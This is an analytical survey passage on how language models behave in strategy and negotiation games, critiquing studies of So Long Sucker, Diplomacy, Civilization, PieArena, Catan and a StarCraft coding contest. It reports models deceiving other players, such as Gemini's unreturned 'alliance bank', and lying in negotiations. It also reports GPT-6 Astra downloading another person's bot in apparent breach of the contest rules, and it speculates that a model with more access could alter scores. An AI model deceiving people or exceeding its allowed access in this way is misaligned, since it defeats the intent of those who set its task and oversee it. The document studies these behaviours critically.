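The absence of notes doesn't support that conclusion, because GPT-OSS is a reasoning model and may have worked out its plans without calling the tool. A model that writes no notes can't contradict them, so it would look perfectly honest in a count of contradictions. Researchers therefore can't use the count of 107 to rank the models by honesty. They would need to know how many public statements each model made alongside a private note, and what share of those statements contradicted the note.

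Gemini's most elaborate scheme was an "alliance bank". It offered to hold the other players' chips, promised to return them later, and eventually declared the bank closed. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* describes this as misleading without technically lying. *So Long Sucker*, a forum post about the project, says more cautiously that Gemini often avoided false statements. Gemini still broke its promise by not returning the chips. A tracker that checked only the next move would probably miss this, because Gemini had promised to return them later.

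The write-up also argues that deception becomes more effective as the game gets more complex, because Gemini's win rate rose from 9% in games with three chips per player to 90% in games with seven. The detailed results in *Deception Scales* make this less convincing:

| Model | 3 chips, silent | 3 chips, talking | 7 chips, silent | 7 chips, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.3% | 34.9% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
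| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.4% | 32.6% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.7% | 16.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.6% | 16.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

If this table is right, the headline compares short games without talking to long games with talking. Even when nobody could talk, Gemini's win rate was about 61 percentage points higher in long games than in short ones, so most of its advantage in long games didn't depend on persuasion. The percentages and the total number of games imply only ten long games with talking and ten without. Gemini would then have won nine with talking and seven without, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.58 by Fisher's exact test).

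The project also ran 16 games with four copies of Gemini. The phrase "alliance bank" disappeared, and the players mentioned a cooperative "rotation" 377 times, compared with 12 times in the other games. The write-up interprets this as evidence that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits weaker players. Alternatively, copies of one model may tend to make and accept the same proposals without judging each other's strength. The even win rates of about 25% don't distinguish between these explanations, since four copies of a model would average 25% however they behaved.

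### A chart without a known source

A chart from September 2026 reportedly shows Claude models lying the most in Diplomacy and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra winning with few lies. It can be traced only to a social-media post, with no identifiable original publisher or published method, so it deserves little weight. If accurate, it would contrast sharply with Every's 2025 showcase, in which Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone.

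The description omits most of the information needed to interpret the result. If the chart counts lies per game, a model that sends many messages will appear less honest than one that sends few, even if both lie at the same rate per message. If it counts broken promises, it may include cases where a model issued an illegal order. The prompts may also have permitted or even recommended deception.

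A low number of lies wouldn't necessarily mean that Astra avoids lying on principle. A player that is already winning has less need to deceive, and in Patel's Clocktower games Astra lied well when its role required it.

### How human and model negotiators talk

Researchers can also compare what models say with what people say in the same situation. Li and colleagues first used their model judge to find eight tactics in about 4,000 human games of Diplomacy. All eight were more common among players who gained supply centers in the same game year. Talking about specific moves correlated most strongly with gaining centers (r = 0.24), followed by building rapport (r = 0.20).

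These links are weak, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. They also don't prove that the tactics helped. Players who wrote more used more of every tactic, and a player who is about to gain a center may have more to discuss.

The researchers then chose 1,000 moments from these games and asked three models to reply to another player's last message. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and the 24-billion-parameter Magistral. Magistral's mix of tactics was closest to that of the human players, and the R1-trained model's was furthest. All three had trouble matching the way people reassured each other and shared personal thoughts.

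This measure may exaggerate some of these differences. For each tactic, Li and colleagues give a speaker 1 if the tactic appears at all and 0 if it doesn't, then divide by the number of sentences. A person who builds rapport somewhere in four sentences scores 0.25, while a model that does so in eight scores 0.125. Longer replies can therefore look less human even if they use the same tactics. Li and colleagues also report cosine distance, which compares the proportions among the tactics and is less sensitive to length.

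Finally, they steered the models through further training rather than prompt instructions, using 18,420 human messages from phases in which the player gained centers. This moved all three models closer to the human mix, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies. They report shifts on the cosine measure of 2.2% for the R1-trained model and 0.7% for Magistral.

The models in this study never played a game, so the study can't show whether the more human style would win more centers or lead to more broken promises. The choice of training messages might also encourage deception, because a player who promises peace and then captures an undefended center gains territory, and the false promise could then become a training example.

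## The same models with different tools, memory and software

If a model gains a function that checks its orders, or loses its diary, its count of broken promises or hold orders can change even though it is no more or less willing to follow instructions. Four kinds of equipment matter most in strategy games:

| Equipment | Example in Diplomacy | What its effect could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that read or check the game state | A function that flags an illegal support order before the turn ends | Closer obedience to the rules |
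| Memory and notes | A diary that lists promises still to keep | Greater honesty |
| Planning or coding aids | A required step that compares several plans | A strong response to a prompt about strategy |
| Open internet access | A search for opening strategies, or for a finished Diplomacy program | Skill that the model itself lacks |

When a planning aid chooses every move, as Cicero's planner did, the language model's instruction following shows only in its messages.

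### Function calls in Dungeons & Dragons

In the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, a referee called the Dungeon Master runs a fantasy world and the other players act as characters in it. *Setting the DC*, a 2025 workshop paper, presents D&D Agents, a simulator of the game's combat in which language models play the referee, the heroes and the monsters. The models act by calling functions that move a figure, attack, cast a spell or check whether one figure can see another.

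The simulator scores the transcripts and function calls on six measures: function usage, parameter fidelity, acting quality, tactical optimality, state tracking and function efficiency. Judging by their names, function usage measures whether a model calls the right function, and parameter fidelity measures whether it fills in the right details.

Suppose a model playing a timid wizard writes, in character, that the wizard ducks behind a pillar and throws fire at a goblin. If the model then calls the spell function but names an orc as the target, it has chosen the right function with the wrong parameter. If its calls are correct but send the wizard charging into the front line, it has abandoned its role. An overall win rate would not distinguish these two failures.

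The abstract of *Setting the DC* reports no model scores, so the paper is more useful here for its design than as evidence of how well models perform.

Scores for correct function calls also depend on the prompt. *Does Reasoning Help LLM Agents Play Dungeons and Dragons?* (Delafuente, Honraopatil and Martin, 2025) tested two small models on turning players' intentions into commands for Avrae, a program that handles the game's rules in online chats. Changing one sentence of the prompt could greatly alter the output. A model that gets the parameters of its calls wrong may therefore need a clearer explanation of the format rather than better tools.

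### Missed warnings in Civilization VI

A model can make the wrong call in the D&D simulator, and in a long game it can also fail to make one at all. Civilization VI is a video game about building an empire, with six ways to win, including science, culture and religion. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) had one language model at a time play against the game's built-in computer opponents, in games that could last more than 300 turns.

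The model plays through 76 tools and gets information about the game only by calling them. One tool returns a few lines with the turn, the score and the empire's income. Another lists the model's units and any enemies near them, and a third shows how close each rival is to winning. The Diplomacy harness, by contrast, includes a text view of the board in every prompt.

In *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), Liam Wilkinson described finding a debugging port in the game and building these tools with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code also tested the tools by playing, and whenever it got stuck, Wilkinson and the agent built a tool to get past the problem.

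In one game, the agent had a dominant trade network and was close to a diplomatic victory, but it had failed to notice French culture spreading through every city on the map over a hundred turns. When it recognized the threat, none of its peaceful countermeasures worked, so it built two nuclear weapons and destroyed Toulouse on turn 305, but France still won. In another game, the agent concentrated on science while France spread Catholicism for 76 turns, although the agent had tools to track religion and standing instructions to use them.

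Wilkinson calls this the "sensorium effect". A person notices banners and movement on the map without trying, while the agent has to decide to check each thing.

Andrews and colleagues measured how often models checked all rivals' progress toward victory in 23 games with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Every model received the same playbook of more than 200 lines, which recommends checking every 20 turns. The models checked only every 30 to 75 turns. They lost 20 games, and in all 20 a check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of those games, the model did not check in the last 20 turns.

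The models checked at least once in 60% of those 20-turn periods. A model that followed the playbook would have done so in all of them, and one that checked every 30 to 75 turns, whatever was happening, would have done so in 27% to 67%. The models therefore don't seem to have checked much more often as defeat approached.

Andrews and colleagues interpret the missed checks as departures from the guidance rather than a lack of ability. The models knew how to make the call, since they made it about four to ten times per game. But remembering a periodic task through thousands of other calls may be a separate ability that they lack. Earlier versions of the playbook contained firm rules, such as spending gold before ending the turn if there was more than 500. The final version only gives advice, so a model that skipped a check ignored a recommendation rather than an order. Having the harness repeat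 the reminder every 20 turns would test whether the models forget, and making the rule firmer would test whether the wording matters.

The researchers did not run the same games without the playbook, so their results show how far the models fell short of the recommended schedule but not how much the playbook changed the models' behavior.

The models also had to keep a diary, which helps them remember their plans and gives the researchers something to check. A model judge extracted 142 concrete plans from it and looked for them in the next ten turns:

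follow-through = (plans carried out + ½ × plans partly carried out) ÷ all plans

A model that carried out five of ten plans and partly carried out two more would score 60%. The average across all plans was 57.7%, and individual models scored between 48.2% and 65.8%. One plan that a model failed to carry out was "Check victory progress".

The average was 40.8% within five turns and 63.4% within 20, so players carried out some plans late rather than abandoning them. A player who sensibly drops a plan when the situation changes also gets a lower score. The labels are fairly trustworthy, since one of the researchers independently labeled 100 of the plans and agreed with the judge on 92. Nobody has tested whether the diary helps, because no model played without it.

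### How much a few long games can show

The models won three of the 23 games. If we treat the games as independent, the true win rate could be between about 3% and 34%. We would need about 90 games with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 13% to 30%, say from adding a better memory. At $31 to $229 per game, that would cost between about $2,800 and $21,000 per version. Andrews and colleagues therefore decline to rank the models.

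The finding about missed checks is better supported than any comparison of wins, because every game offers many chances to check and all four models checked too rarely. However, it comes from one playbook, and 19 of the 23 games used the same map. It also doesn't show that checking more often would have prevented any defeats. The agent in Wilkinson's game had no working response by the time it saw the French threat, and an earlier warning would have helped only if the agent had known how to respond.

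A separate benchmark, also called *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), collected far more games by giving the model less to do. The model sets the overall strategy for an empire in Civilization V, and the game's own AI moves the units. Eight players compete in each of 307 games. The researchers also estimated each player's chance of winning on every turn, which provides more information per game than the final result does.

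They gave each model two kinds of equipment. In the simple setup, it read a full report on the game every turn. In the briefed setup, the weaker model GPT-OSS-120B condensed the details into summaries on the military, the economy and diplomacy, and the main model could tell it what to focus on. On a rating scale where the game's own strategic AI has 1500 points, three models responded very differently:

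| Model | Simple | Briefed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 1421 | 1496 | +75 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1436 | 1503 | +67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1497 | 1398 | −99 |

Sonnet was the best of these three models in the simple setup and the worst in the briefed one, so their ranking depended on the setup. The result for Sonnet is the least certain, because it played only 28 games and some players' ratings took 50 to 60 games to settle.

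The briefings also changed which victories the models pursued. With briefings, Sonnet spent 77.6% of its game time pursuing a science victory, compared with 65.0% without them. DeepSeek V3.2 increased its time on diplomatic victory from 27.4% to 46.7%. Nobody had asked for either change. If an experimenter had added briefings and a prompt about diplomacy at the same time, DeepSeek's shift would have looked like instruction following.

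### A harness for two negotiators

Planning aids have more to do in negotiation, because a player has to guess what the other side wants. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on bargaining exercises from business-school courses. Two parties have up to six rounds of messages to agree on, for example, the terms of a job.

Each model negotiated with and without a harness of two modules. One module tracks the state of the talks and infers the other side's preferences, and the other sets goals and tactics for the next round. The researchers also tested the modules separately, but the results below come from using both together, so they can't be credited to either one alone.

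The main score is the value a deal creates for both sides, compared with having no deal, as a fraction of the most any deal could create. Suppose a job offer is worth 70 points to a candidate whose best alternative is worth 50, and 88 points to a recruiter whose best alternative is worth 60. The deal creates 20 + 28 = 48 points. If the best possible deal would create 60, this one scores 48/60, or 0.80.

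In one exercise, each model negotiated 20 times with a copy of itself. Pairs of business students averaged 0.87 on the same exercise. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Score without harness | Score with harness | Verified deals without harness | Verified deals with harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 19 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.86 | 20 | 12 |
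| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 19 | 20 |
| Grok-4.1 Fast | 0.84 | 0.93 | 18 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 19 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.95 | 0.95 | 20 | 18 |
| Grok-4 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 18 | 18 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the harness helps weaker models catch up and adds little for the strongest. This is partly because scores cannot exceed 1. GPT-5 started at 0.96, so it could have gained at most 0.04.

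The gains of some weaker models are also less clear than they look, because the averages leave out negotiations without a verified deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 20 verified deals without the harness and only 12 with it, a drop unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.003 by Fisher's exact test). If the omitted negotiations are counted as creating no value, Flash's score falls from 0.75 to 0.52 with the harness, and Grok-3's falls from 0.81 to 0.72. Claude Opus 4.5 then has the largest gain of all 13 models, from 0.76 to 0.90. This calculation may be too harsh, since some pairs could have reached a deal but reported its terms inconsistently.

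The harness had mixed effects on instruction following when different models negotiated with each other. The rules require the final deal in a fixed, machine-readable format. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced valid output in 61.9% of cases without the harness and 72.0% with it, and Opus 4.5 improved from 68.3% to 74.5%. Their failures often came from adding an explanation to an otherwise correct answer. But in exercises with several issues, the share of deal values that Sonnet calculated correctly fell from 80.0% to 56.8% with the harness. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra notes gave the model too much text to handle.

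Honesty also changed with the harness. According to a model judge, Opus 4.5 lied less (19.1% of the time, down from 26.8%), while GPT-4.1 lied more (45.7%, up from 32.9%). The gap between the two models therefore grew from 6.1 to 26.6 percentage points.

All these negotiations have only two parties, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. A Diplomacy player has to track six rivals who also make deals with one another, so a harness that helps in a job negotiation might fail in Diplomacy, or it might help even more.

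### Catan agents that rewrite their prompts or code

The PieArena harness stays the same from game to game, whereas Belle, Barnes and colleagues (2025) let models change their own harness in *Agents of Change*. The models played Settlers of Catan, a board game in which players collect resources, build settlements and race to ten points. People usually play it in groups of three or four and trade with each other. In this study, each agent faced only one opponent, a conventional search program, so the study could not test alliances.

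The simplest agent received the raw state of the game and chose a move. A second received a clearer description and strategy advice written by people. In a third design, one copy of the model rewrote the prompt for another copy that played. The rewriter could see the results of earlier games, read files and search the web. It revised the prompt over ten rounds on a small map, and the playing copy then used the best prompt in ten new games on the full map.

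| Average points | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw game state | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Advice written by people | 3.8 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Prompt rewritten by the model | 4.4 | 7.2 | 3.7 |

Claude nearly doubled its score with its own prompt, though it still won only one game in ten. Mistral did worse with the human advice than without it. With ten games per condition, only Claude's gain is large enough to be meaningful.

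Claude may have written a better prompt, or it may have followed its prompt more closely than the other models followed theirs. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because each model followed a prompt it had written itself. Swapping the prompts would help. If GPT-4o also scored about seven points with Claude's prompt, the prompt would explain most of the result, whereas if only Claude did, the ability to use the prompt would matter more. Some of the strategy may also have come from human players online, through the web search.

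In the last design, a team of agents wrote the playing program from scratch. These programs scored 2.7 to 2.8 points in the paper's main results, barely above the 2.3 for random play, but 4.0 to 6.1 in its appendix. Both ranges are for the best of ten generations of programs, and picking the best favors lucky programs. The finished program can play without consulting a language model, so its score measures how well the model writes code. An instruction such as "never trade with the leader" would affect play only if the model had written it into the program.

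### The downloaded StarCraft program

A model with open internet access can write its own program, but it can also find one that someone else wrote. In StarSkirmish, a contest created by Kai McPheeters, language models have an hour to write a C++ program that plays StarCraft: Brood War, a real-time strategy game. On October 2, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was losing to strong programs written by people. It then downloaded Stardust, a program Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen wrote in 2020 that led a ranking of human-written programs.

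La Nación's *Pusieron a un bot de GPT-6 Astra a jugar al StarCraft* (2026) reproduces the post in which McPheeters called this cheating. McPheeters restored Astra's earlier code and let it continue. Astra's own program later beat some high-ranking opponents.

News reports disagree about whether the rules forbade the download. Adnkronos' *GPT-6 Astra perde a StarCraft e, per vincere, decide di barare* says that Astra broke them. *Модель GPT-6 Astra скачала чужого бота во время турнира StarCraft* (2026) describes Stardust only as a resource that the rules had not provided for. Bauer gives the most specific account in *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot*, reporting that the contest let models train against established programs but expressly barred them from reading the source code. If Bauer is right, the download broke a rule. Stardust's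 license also forbids entering modified copies in StarCraft AI contests without Nielsen's written permission.

Judging whether Astra followed instructions also requires knowing its prompt, and Bauer doesn't report whether the prompt included the ban. If it did, Astra disobeyed a direct instruction. If Astra was told only to write a program of its own, copying Stardust still missed the obvious intent. If it was told to write the strongest possible program, with no mention of sources, the prompt is at least partly at fault.

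The headline of Kotzer (2026), *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat*, attributes the download to frustration, and McPheeters used the same word. But the sequence of events shows neither a human emotion nor an intention to break the rules, as *Модель GPT-6 Astra скачала чужого бота во время турнира StarCraft* points out.

Astra could do this only because it had a network connection, as Clubic notes. In the Diplomacy harness, a model can lie or play badly, but it can't replace itself with Cicero. Each added form of access gives a model new ways to pursue the stated goal without doing what the prompt writer wanted. A model with a network connection can copy a stronger program, and if it also has permission to edit files, it might alter an opponent's code or the recorded score. The prompt writer has to foresee these actions and rule them out, or rely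 on the model to understand that "write your own program" excludes them.

A good record in a closed harness is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave with more access. Without network access, Astra would have submitted its own program and looked obedient. One episode is also not enough to estimate how often copying happens or to conclude that Astra is less obedient than Claude Opus 5.5, its main rival in the contest.

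### Varying the prompt and the tools together

No experiment described above varies the prompt and the tools independently of each other in a game with alliances. O'Neill and colleagues changed the prompts of negotiators in Cooperate to Compete but left their tools alone. Chen and colleagues did roughly the reverse in Civilization V. Belle and colleagues changed prompts, web access and code, but mostly together.

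A two-by-two design would fill the gap. The experimenter picks two prompts and two sets of tools and tests all four combinations. Suppose a model playing England has promised to support a French attack. One prompt is the baseline, and the other adds "Carry out every support you promise." In half of the trials, the model can also call a function that checks whether a support order is legal. The experimenter saves the game just after the talks and replays the order phase 120 times with each combination. These invented figures show how often England gives the promised support:

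| | No order checker | Order checker |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 30% | 45% |
| Prompt to keep promises | 40% | 75% |

Without the checker, the instruction raises the rate by only 10 points, and the model looks hard to steer. With the checker, the same instruction raises it by 30 points. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

(75 − 45) − (40 − 30) = 20 points

The most likely explanation is that the model often tried to obey but wrote illegal orders. With a target of 100%, miscalibration falls from 60/70 (0.86) without the checker to 25/55 (0.45) with it. An experimenter who had changed the prompt and the tools at the same time would have seen only a rise from 30% to 75%, and could not have told how many of the 45 points came from each change.

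If the bottom-right figure were 55%, the prompt would add 10 points with or without the checker, so the effects of the two changes would add up. If the checker instead raised the rate to 75% under both prompts, the instruction would have no effect once the model could write legal orders. The improvement would then come from fewer mistakes rather than better instruction following.

Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many trials as detecting an average effect of the same size. With 120 replays per combination, the 95% interval for the 20-point interaction would run from about 3 to 37 points. At Duffy and colleagues' prices, all 480 replays would cost less than $40.

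The same design would suit StarSkirmish. Two prompts would be identical except that one explicitly bans using other people's code, and each would be run with the network open and with it closed. The closed-network runs would show how well each model programs without outside help, while the others would show how often it copies code and whether the explicit ban stops it.
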